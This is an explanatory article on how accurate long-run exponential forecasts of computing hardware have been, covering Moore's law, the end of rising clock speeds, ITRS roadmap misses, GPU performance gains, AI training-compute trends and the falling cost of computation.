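# How reliable long-run exponential extrapolations of computing hardware and cluster scale have been

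## Exponential trends and how a forecast from them is judged

For decades, computer chips, disks, networks and whole machines have improved exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known case is Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers and economists have drawn similar curves for storage, the cost of a calculation and, more recently, the large machines that train AI models. The curves have held long enough that people plan by them. Chipmakers use them to set targets, cloud companies to set prices, and AI forecasters to estimate how much computing power the world will have in 2030. A forecast made by carrying a fitted past trend into the future is an extrapolation, and its horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about. How accurate such forecasts have been depends on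 what they predicted and how their accuracy is measured.

### Growth factor, doubling time and the fitted line

A quantity grows exponentially if each year multiplies it by the same number. That number is the growth factor, g. A growth factor of 1.5x a year means 50% growth. Starting from x(0), the quantity after t years is

x(t) = x(0) × g^t

and setting g^t equal to 2 gives the time it takes to double:

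doubling time = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated in November 2026, lists some current rates. The computation that goes into training the largest language models grows 5x a year, which the formula converts to a doubling every 5.2 months. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year (nine months), and the chip performance that a dollar buys grows 1.49x (1.7 years).

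| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 3.8 years | 2.5x | 6.2x |
| 1.6x | 18 months | 10x | 110x |
| 2.0x | 12 months | 32x | 1,024x |
| 2.5x | 9 months | 98x | 9,500x |
| 5x | 5 months | 3,125x | 9.8 million x |

The rows for 1.6x and 2.0x show why small errors in the growth rate matter. Doubling every 18 months and doubling every 12 months give fairly close forecasts over a year or two, but after ten years the first gives about 110x and the second 1,024x, a ninefold gap. In general, a forecast with the wrong growth factor is off by a factor of (forecast g / actual g)^t, so the error grows exponentially with the horizon.

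The usual way to find g is to plot the logarithm of each observation against its date and draw the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances. With logarithms to base 10, the slope b is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and g = 10^b, so a slope of 0.4 means 2.5x a year. Reading the line at a later date gives the forecast. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, fitted such lines to 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Speed grew 2.5x a year and the number of chips per machine 1.6x. For their forecast, they started from the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus with 200,000 chips, and multiplied its chip count by 1.6 for each year, which is simpler than extending the fitted line. The leading machine is usually above that line, so a forecast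 that starts from it stays above the line by the same factor in every later year.

Fitted growth rates come with an interval. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, got theirs by resampling their data 1,000 times, multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, and refitting the line each time. Such an interval covers uncertainty about the past rate, not about whether that rate will last, and it can still be wide. Pilz and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 1.45x to 1.78x per year for growth in chip count, which compounds to between 41x and about 320x over ten years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the histories of 53 technologies to test a formula for the typical size of forecast errors at each horizon.

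"Exponential" is also used loosely to mean little more than "fast". Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, trace a long dispute between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and his critic Ilkka Tuomi to this ambiguity. They say Tuomi denied that computing had grown by a constant factor per period, and Kurzweil answered as if Tuomi had denied that it had grown enormously.

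### What engineers can make, what a dollar buys, what somebody builds

People often speak of "the growth of computing" as one curve. It is at least three, and different forces push each of them.

Some exponential trends describe what engineers can make, such as transistor density or chip speed. Research and manufacturing skill drive these trends, and physical limits can stop them. For example, processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004.

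Price-performance is the computing speed or storage capacity that a dollar buys after inflation. It depends on factory capacity, demand and the seller's margin as well as engineering. Muehlhauser and Rieber show that computations per dollar kept growing exponentially after clock speed stalled, because chipmakers put several processors on one chip. By contrast, the cost per gigabyte of hard disks had fallen for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011 and prices rose. Companies that had counted on ever cheaper drives struggled to offer their planned services at the planned prices.

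The number of chips in a machine, its cost and an industry's total spending depend on budgets. Pilz and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of AI supercomputers mainly to a surge in investment. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for those of governments and universities, although largely the same chipmakers supplied both. Budgets can also make hardware depart from a trend. The November 2026 edition of the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of scientific supercomputers, had only 27 new machines, the fewest since the list began in 1993. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up memory and other components, and explicitly not to slower technical progress.

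A single trend can reflect both engineering progress and purchasing choices. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip rose 1.6x a year in the leading machines, against 1.28x to 1.38x for AI chips in general, probably because builders of record machines buy the best chips on the market. A forecaster who treats 1.6x as the rate of progress in chip design is therefore probably also extrapolating that buying habit.

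### The units

Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A machine's peak speed is its chip count times the maker's figure for each chip, and it is higher than the speed the machine reaches on real work. China's LineShine, the current leader of the TOP500 list, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the list's benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), which is about 80% of its peak (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026).

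A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. Pilz and colleagues compare it to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Using fewer bits reduces the work per operation and allows more operations per second. HPL uses 64 bits, whereas AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and has since been moving to 8. Colossus has a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about ninety times LineShine's HPL score, but that ratio compares a theoretical 16-bit peak with a measured 64-bit result. Chips also differ in how much they gain from short formats. LineShine, which has only general-purpose processors, runs just 3.6 times faster in mixed precision than in 64-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Machines with accelerators, the chips built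 for many parallel calculations, gain more. The choice of format also affects measured growth rates. The speed of company-owned AI machines grew 2.7x a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.0x a year in the fastest format each machine offers.

Analysts compare sites with different chips by converting their capacity to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a site's peak 8-bit speed by 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the peak of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that figure because it assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero, which most AI training does not do. Epoch AI's list of AI data centers puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's complex in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.11 million H100e.

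Colossus 2 in that list is a site, meaning a group of buildings near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 km, with a common owner or operator. The buildings may or may not have fast links between them. A cluster is a set of computers on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Five unconnected buildings with 200,000 chips each make a million-chip site, but the largest cluster there has 200,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues forecast machines on a single campus and excluded 36 entries that did not clearly form one cluster, so checking their forecast against a list of sites may make it look more accurate than it is.

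IT power is the electricity that the computers draw, without cooling and other overhead. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a default of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power on the list, with 1,037 MW compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2. At the default ratios, however, Colossus 2 has the higher facility power, at roughly 1,320 MW compared with 1,240 MW for New Carlisle.

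### How the choice of data changes the rate

Analysts have estimated very different growth rates for training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, even though its history is well documented. Sevilla and colleagues report that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or 11.5x a year. Alex Lyzhov, who added later models, found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, or less than 1.4x a year. Sevilla and colleagues' own estimate for 2010 to 2022 is a doubling every 5.6 months, or 4.4x a year.

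Much of the conflict comes from one system, AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind released in 2017. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation. An outlier this large steepens the trend line for a period that ends with it and flattens the line for a period that starts with it. AlphaGo Zero was also unusual because most of its computation went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the ten largest models at each date and found growth of 4.2x a year since 2018 without AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master, and 3.3x with them.

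A trend fitted only to record-holders can mislead, because records are few and by definition atypical, and one unusually large project can exclude every smaller system from the data for years. Sevilla and colleagues caution against such fits for that reason. AI supercomputers illustrate the problem more clearly. The machine with the most chips in the top ten was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 in January 2019, and Colossus, with 200,000, in March 2025. That is growth of 1.38x a year, compared with 1.6x for the full set of leading machines. Growth from Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine of 2013 with 48,000 accelerators, to Colossus was only about 1.13x a year. Pilz and colleagues say that starting before 2019 would probably have lowered their own estimate too, but their earlier data were too thin to use.

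The usual fix is to take the top ten models at each date, which makes the estimate less sensitive to the exact cut-off. When Epoch AI varied the cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, the growth of training compute since 2010 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. The estimate still depends on the type of selection rule. Epoch AI's older definition, which picked models well above the average of their time, gave 3.7x a year on the same data. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) similarly found that selecting models by their distance from the cost trend left out many early ones and flattened the curve.

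A trend can also overstate long-run growth if it starts while a field is still catching up. The training compute of language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017 to 2024, but it began far below that of the largest AI systems of the day. After language models caught up around 2020, the training compute of the largest ones grew about 5x a year.

### Three ways to score a forecast

Once its date arrives, a forecast can be judged on its growth rate, on the level it predicted for that date, or on how early or late a milestone came. Epoch AI's check on training compute allows all three comparisons. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations in May 2020. At 4x growth a year, the largest model of March 2023 should have needed about 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10^25. The forecast did well on all three measures. Growth was 4.5x a year instead of 4x, the level was about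 a third higher than forecast, and the milestone came three months early.

The forecast also relies on hindsight, because the 4x rate came from data that included GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that a forecaster in mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2x a year using all notable models, or 6.9x using the ten largest. Those rates give about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25, which are well below and well above the actual value and differ almost ninefold after less than three years.

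Level and lateness are tied together by the speed of the trend:

years late = ln(forecast level / actual level) / ln g

where g is the rate at which the quantity is really growing. A level that is half the forecast means five months' delay if the quantity grows 5x a year, and more than seven years' delay if it grows 1.1x. The same miss therefore looks trivial for AI training and dreadful for a mature technology. If a trend stops altogether, as clock speed did, lateness has no final value, because the milestone slips another year every year.

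A forecast can also get the growth rate right and the level wrong. From late 2015, some very large AI models appeared that used at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones. Sevilla and colleagues found that the ordinary models kept growing at their old pace. Someone who had extended the ordinary trend in 2014 would have had its rate right but underestimated the largest models by a factor of at least a hundred. When a trend moves in steps, a forecast's apparent accuracy also depends on when it is checked. AI chip performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over, so a forecast of steady 1.49x growth would have looked like a failure at one date and a success soon after.

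Finally, the outcome a forecast is judged against is often an estimate too. Epoch AI's list puts Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e and its dashboard puts it at 1.5 million, though the difference may only reflect when each was updated. For machines growing 2.5x a year, that gap equals about four months of growth, so a forecast of the largest AI site can't be scored more precisely than that.

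## Transistors, clock speed and the performance of a single chip

The longest test of an exponential forecast in computing began in April 1965, when Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the magazine article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). An integrated circuit holds many components, mainly transistors, on one piece of silicon. Moore explained that adding components makes each one cheaper, until manufacturing flaws ruin so many of the larger circuits that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the trend to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

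In 1965, Moore forecast that chip complexity would double every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had only five data points, all from 1959 to 1964. The forecast still did well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that complexity doubled nine times instead of ten in the decade to 1975. Growth was therefore 1.87x a year instead of 2x, and complexity in 1975 was half the forecast level, a delay of one year.

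Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth into its causes before extending it. Components per chip had doubled about every year since 1959, for a total increase of about 65,000-fold. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had fitted 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", such as filling the idle space between components. This was the largest of the three factors, and Moore thought it was nearly exhausted, because the best memory chip of 1975 wasted so little space that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Chip area and line width could keep improving as before, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. That was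 slightly cautious, since a 640-fold gain over sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years. Extending the 1965 line for another decade would have given a figure 32 times higher than the revised forecast.

Moore also expected chips with "several million components" within ten years. One-megabit memory chips, which appeared in 1986, had about two million, counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors. The forecast was nearly right for memory and about ten times too high for processors.

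### Transistor counts since 1975

Processor transistor counts kept doubling about every two years for decades. *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025), the standard textbook on processor design, lists 134,000 transistors for Intel's 80286 of 1982 and 1.17 billion for its Core i7 of 2010. That is an 8,700-fold increase in 28 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

Growth has slowed since. The book's opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, compares the Core i7 with Apple's M2 of 2022, which has 20 billion transistors, and concludes that Moore's law would have given about five times as many. Its expected figure of 105.9 billion allows for 13 years of growth, whereas 12 years gives 75 billion and a gap of just under fourfold. The actual doubling time over the period was about 2.9 years. The gap also depends on the starting point and the chips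 compared. For Intel's processors over a longer period, it had reached about fifteenfold by 2018.

The M2 is a laptop chip, and the largest chips have stayed closer to Moore's line. Nvidia's Blackwell, made on a 4-nanometre process, packs about 130 million transistors into each square millimetre, and its successor Rubin, on a 3-nanometre process, about 180 million. The machines that print chips can expose at most about 850 square millimetres at once, which limits a single piece of silicon to roughly 110 billion transistors at Blackwell's density and 150 billion at Rubin's. Doubling every two years from the Core i7 would have required 150 billion in 2024 and 300 billion in 2026. Nvidia keeps transistors per package about on that line by joining two full-size pieces, but the package contains some seven times as much silicon as the Core i7 did. Density alone has doubled about every three years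 from the Core i7 to Rubin.

Manufacturing process names hide this slowdown. They once referred to a physical dimension, but by 2003 chipmakers were announcing "90 nm" processes whose narrowest wiring had a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 110 to 120 nm. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of the newest generation, its 2-nanometre process, at the end of 2025. TSMC rates it at only about 1.15 times the density of its 3-nanometre process for a typical mix of circuits.

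Part of the reason is SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre process and N3E, the main version of its 3-nanometre process. The cell shrank only modestly at 2 nanometres. Chips that need a lot of on-chip memory, as AI chips do, therefore gain much less from a new process than the increase in logic density suggests.

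### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

For three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard of IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Each new generation of chips shrank every length to about 0.7 of what it was. Capacitance then falls to 0.7 as well, the transistor switches about 1.4 times as fast, and engineers can lower the voltage to 0.7. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the chip does almost three times as much work per second and gives off no more heat. Moore had anticipated the result in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power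 per unit area.

The voltage matters most because the formula squares it. If it stops falling, the heat from each square millimetre grows with every generation, even if the clock speed stays where it is:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
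| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage it needs a lower threshold, but a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In the industry's 2001 roadmap, as described in Kahng (2002), *ITRS-2001 Overview*, the threshold of the fastest chips was to fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007. Leakage was expected to rise a hundredfold over that period, or tenfold for every 0.07 volts, and a thousandfold by 2016. Leaking transistors consume power even when idle, and Hennessy and colleagues report that leakage accounts for as much as half of the total power in some high-performance chips.

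Designers had departed from Dennard's rule well before it failed. Horowitz (2014) attributes the exponential rise in processor power partly to supply voltages that fell more slowly than the rule required. Intel's 80386 used about 2 watts, and a recent Xeon server chip uses 270, which is near the limit of air cooling.

According to Kahng's slides, clock speed had doubled with each generation, but only 1.4x of that came from faster transistors. The other 1.4x came from doing less work in each cycle. Like Moore's cleverness, that second gain could be used up, because a usable clock signal can't be shorter than about six to eight times the delay of a simple logic gate, and a practical processor core needs about 14 to 16 times that delay.

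In 2004 Intel cancelled its fastest single-processor projects and turned to chips with several processors, or cores. Its Pentium 4 Xeon ran at 3.2 GHz (billion cycles per second) in 2003, and its top Xeon of 2022 ran at the same speed, though it could reach 5.1 GHz in short bursts before it got too warm.

### The industry's clock forecasts

Chipmakers published forecasts of clock speed up to the time it stalled. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly wrote the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast covering about fifteen years that they updated annually. The figures for the 1999 edition come from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), those for the 2001 edition from Kahng's slides, and those for the 2003 edition from ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology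 Characteristics* (2003). The last column lists fast chips that were on sale, with their burst speed in brackets.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.9 GHz | 3.1 GHz | 3.0 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 3.3 GHz (3.6) |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 4.0 GHz (4.2) |

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors made excellent forecasts over two to four years, but over thirteen years the 2003 edition's clock speed forecast was too high by a factor of ten. That edition projected growth of 22% a year, reaching 53 GHz in 2018, while actual growth was under 2% a year.

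The 2003 edition had the worst clock forecast of the three. The 2001 edition had put the supply voltage of fast chips at 0.4 volts in 2016, and the 2003 edition raised that to 0.8 volts, which is close to what happened. At a given clock speed, doubling the voltage quadruples the switching power, so the clock forecast should have come down, but it went up by more than a third. The roadmap did not list a chip's maximum power among the reasons for slower clocks until 2007. The 2007 edition restarted the forecast at 4.7 GHz with growth of about 8% a year, which still gives more than 9 GHz for 2016.

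Not every number in the roadmap was meant as a prediction. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the project, and the industry called a requirement without a known solution a "red brick". Readers outside the industry could easily miss the difference. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil used the 2002 roadmap to plot clock speeds from 2001 to 2016, and Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that actual speeds fell far short of his line. The 2002 roadmap was a minor update to the 2001 edition, so its figure for 2016 was probably close to 28.8 GHz. Intel had given up on the faster clocks by the time the book came out.

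### Whether planning made the trend come true

The roadmap is central to the popular explanation that Moore's law held because everyone planned for it. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials, design software and packaging, all from different companies, and each has to invest years ahead. With a shared schedule, each company knows when the others will be ready. According to Kahng's slides, the industry could not progress without such coordination. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of the law as "the only stable ruler" companies can rely on, though he finds such praise odd for a rule that Moore himself had to revise.

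There is good evidence that firms treated the forecasts as targets. According to the ITRS, chipmakers often tried to reach the roadmap's figures ahead of schedule to lead the industry, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. The 1994 edition assumed three years for each 0.7x shrink, but the industry took about two years from 1995 to 2001. Later editions kept predicting a return to three years, and Kahng noted on a slide showing one such prediction that it had been made before.

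The clock forecasts are a useful check on this explanation. They appeared in the same document and the same companies planned around them, yet they still missed by a factor of ten. Shared targets can coordinate suppliers and speed up progress that physics allows, but they did not solve the problem of leakage. Similarly, planning could not have doubled the fuel economy of cars every two years.

Meeting the targets also took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates the number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing the industry's research spending by the pay of skilled workers. Doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. Forecasters who extend the density curve are therefore also assuming that companies will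 keep increasing their research, and the curve alone doesn't show whether they will.

### Performance of a single processor

What users notice is how fast programs run, and this has changed pace more often than transistor counts have. Hennessy and colleagues measure it with a set of standard programs and find five periods:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
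| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | Better chip technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | New designs, much faster clocks |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Heat limits clock speed |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | Limits to splitting up work |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8.0 years | Slower growth in transistors |

In the fast period, better chip technology alone would have made processors about 35% faster each year. The rest of the gain came from designs that overlapped the steps of successive instructions, ran several instructions at once and kept recently used data close by. By 2003 processors were 7.5 times as fast as chip technology alone would have made them. Extending the 52% annual rate from 2003 to 2022 would have given a forecast of a 2,850-fold gain, but processors became about 15 times faster. The forecast would have been nearly 200 times too high, a far larger error than extending transistor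 counts would have produced.

Extra cores did not restore the old pace, because many programs can't use them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster, a limit called Amdahl's law. The later rates in the table probably overstate single-core growth, because the fastest results since 2007 have come from software that automatically spreads work over several cores. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson's 2018 Turing lecture, put single-core growth in the previous year at just 3%. The newer edition's average is 9%, so a single year can be an unreliable guide to the trend.

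### How accelerators kept going

The chips that train AI models escaped this slowdown by doing a narrower job. An ordinary processor uses much of its area and power to work out which instructions to run next, for example by guessing which way a program will branch. A graphics processor (GPU) uses that space for thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers. This suits AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, because the individual multiplications don't depend on each other. Adding more units therefore makes the chip faster without a faster clock.

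Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, presented the results in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second when running a trained AI model, and the H100 could perform 4,000 trillion. That is a thousandfold gain in a decade, or a doubling every year, which NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* links to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At the National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the gain at 5,000x over twelve years. Nvidia breaks both totals down into factors:

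| Source of gain | 1,000x in 10 years | 5,000x in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2x | 2x |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x |
| More silicon | – | 2x |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x |

Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers gave the largest gain. The circuitry of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth as much as a 32-bit one. Measured energy use agrees fairly well, since multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers on a 7-nanometre chip takes about 19 times as much energy as multiplying two 8-bit integers, according to figures in Hennessy and colleagues. The newest chips use 4 bits, which Nvidia counts as another doubling. Only two more halvings remain before numbers reach a single bit, and AI models may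 lose too much accuracy well before then.

A chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction, however little arithmetic follows, so Nvidia reduced this overhead with specialised instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Once arithmetic takes most of the energy, there is little overhead left to remove. Sparsity doubles performance only when half of a model's numbers are zero, which rules out most AI training. Nvidia has also already made the easy gains from using more silicon, because its dies are close to the largest size that printing machines can expose. Further growth means putting more dies into each package, which adds cost and power.

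Manufacturing is the only factor on the list whose gains engineers have repeated generation after generation. Nvidia credits it with 2.5x in ten years, as its chips went from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one. That is slightly less than 10% a year, close to the recent rate for ordinary processors. The other three factors account for 400x of the 1,000x. Extending a yearly doubling for another decade requires Nvidia to find new one-off gains as large as those. It may well find some, but the past rate of improvement is weak evidence that it will.

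Growth is also much slower if the number format stays the same. GPU speed in 32-bit arithmetic has grown about 1.35x a year, which is within the range Pilz and colleagues give for AI chips in general and amounts to only a twentyfold increase in ten years.

### A forecast of when GPU progress will stop

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, forecast when GPUs' 32-bit speed will stop growing. It models how a GPU's speed depends on its features, then how far those features can improve if transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. Both parts are fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The paper reports that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all past progress. Manufacturing is a minor factor in Nvidia's breakdown, but that breakdown also counts gains from shorter number formats, special instructions and sparsity. Peak 32-bit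 speed leaves out the gains from shorter formats and most of the gains from the other two.

The model predicted that performance per GPU would plateau at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, starting between 2027 and 2035. That window opens next month, so it is too early to check the date, but the level is easier to check. AMD's MI300X, on sale since December 2023, has a peak 32-bit speed of about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, already above the low end of the range. If speeds grow from there at Pilz and colleagues' rates of 1.28x to 1.38x a year, they would reach the upper end between 2029 and 2031, well inside the forecast window.

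However, the MI300X shows a weakness in the forecast. It gets its speed from several pieces of silicon in one package, and a limit on transistor size does not limit how many pieces a company can join. If packages keep growing, speed per GPU could pass 10^15 FLOP/s without smaller transistors, though silicon and power would increase in proportion. The forecast would then be wrong about the chips that customers buy but might still be right about transistors.

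## The cost and energy of a computation

A chip that gets faster only by using more silicon and more power also costs more to buy and to run. Most users care mainly about the price of a given amount of computation. Economists have traced that price back to the days when clerks did arithmetic by hand.

### From pencil and paper to the microprocessor

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) has the longest series, with prices and speeds for 253 devices from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. It measures speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Each machine's cost is its price spread over its working life, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, plus running costs. After inflation, the cost of a given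 amount of computing fell by a factor of seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, or about 1.2x a year.

Almost all of that came after the Second World War. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, when electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones, and the rate has varied a great deal since then:

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Growth over ten years at that rate |
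|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 1.01x | 1.1x |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57x | 91x |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53x | 70x |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44x | 38x |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24x | 9x |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10x | 1,700x |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84x | 440x |

Extending one decade's rate into the next would often have given a very poor forecast. The 1975–1985 rate would have predicted a ninefold gain from 1985 to 1995, but the actual gain was about 1,700-fold, nearly 200 times as much. Nordhaus could not establish why progress had slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, which suggests that a forecaster in 1985 had little chance of knowing it was about to speed up.

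A series this long has to compare machines that did different jobs. Nordhaus measured speed by the time an addition took up to the 1940s, then by formulas that combined arithmetic speed with memory, and finally by sets of real programs. To check the chained index, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index. The error is small for an index with so many links, though he considers the figures from before 1945 very uncertain.

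The price of a computation has also fallen faster than the price of a computer. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell 23% a year relative to general prices, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell 50% a year or more (both as logarithmic rates). One reason is that the price of a computer covers more than its processor. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809, with the rest going on the disk, case, software and so on.

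In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT collected data on calculations per second per dollar, in 2004 dollars, for machines from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. They kept only the machines that beat every earlier one and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. Koh and Magee (2008) extended the method to energy technology in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* and found slower progress there. Muehlhauser and Rieber carried the computing data forward to 2014. According to *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of such estimates by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the extended data show a tenfold gain about every five years since 1940, or 1.56x a year. That agrees with Nordhaus's average of about 1.57x since 1945, but the agreement is weaker evidence because much of the data behind both series comes from the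 same collection by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Koh and Magee assumed a constant rate. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested that assumption on the same data and rejected it because the doubling times had been getting shorter. They then tried several accelerating curves, which fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, and one reached infinite performance at a finite date. They took this as a reason to doubt that the trends could last, and progress in computing per dollar did slow over the next decade.

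### The slowdown of the 2010s

AI Impacts found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years (1.78x a year) over the previous quarter century. For roughly 2011 to 2017, it found tenfold growth only every 10 to 16 years (1.15x to 1.26x a year). The newer figure covers the cheapest hardware available, measured by peak 32-bit speed or by scores on a common processor test.

Fits over long periods obscured the change for a while. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show 1.77x a year for 2000 to 2014 as a whole, but AI Impacts noticed that the data dropped sharply in the last few years.

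Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They combined processors' scores on sets of real programs with their inflation-adjusted prices, and fitted a trend line whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. Computing per dollar for ordinary processors (CPUs) rose by an average factor of 1.57 a year up to 2005, 1.23 from 2005 to 2015 and 1.03 from 2015 to 2022. They date the main slowdown to the mid-2010s, but in their figures the growth rate had already fallen sharply after 2005.

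These percentages cannot be compared directly with Nordhaus's because they use a different logarithm. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so his 45% a year means 1.57x a year. Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms, so their 19.5% a year also means 1.57x.

The 1.03x average for recent years combines very different results. For servers that run many jobs at once, computing per dollar grew 1.10x to 1.13x a year. For a single job with heavy floating-point arithmetic, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and scientific computing may have raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point arithmetic, and that the shortages after 2020 pushed it up further.

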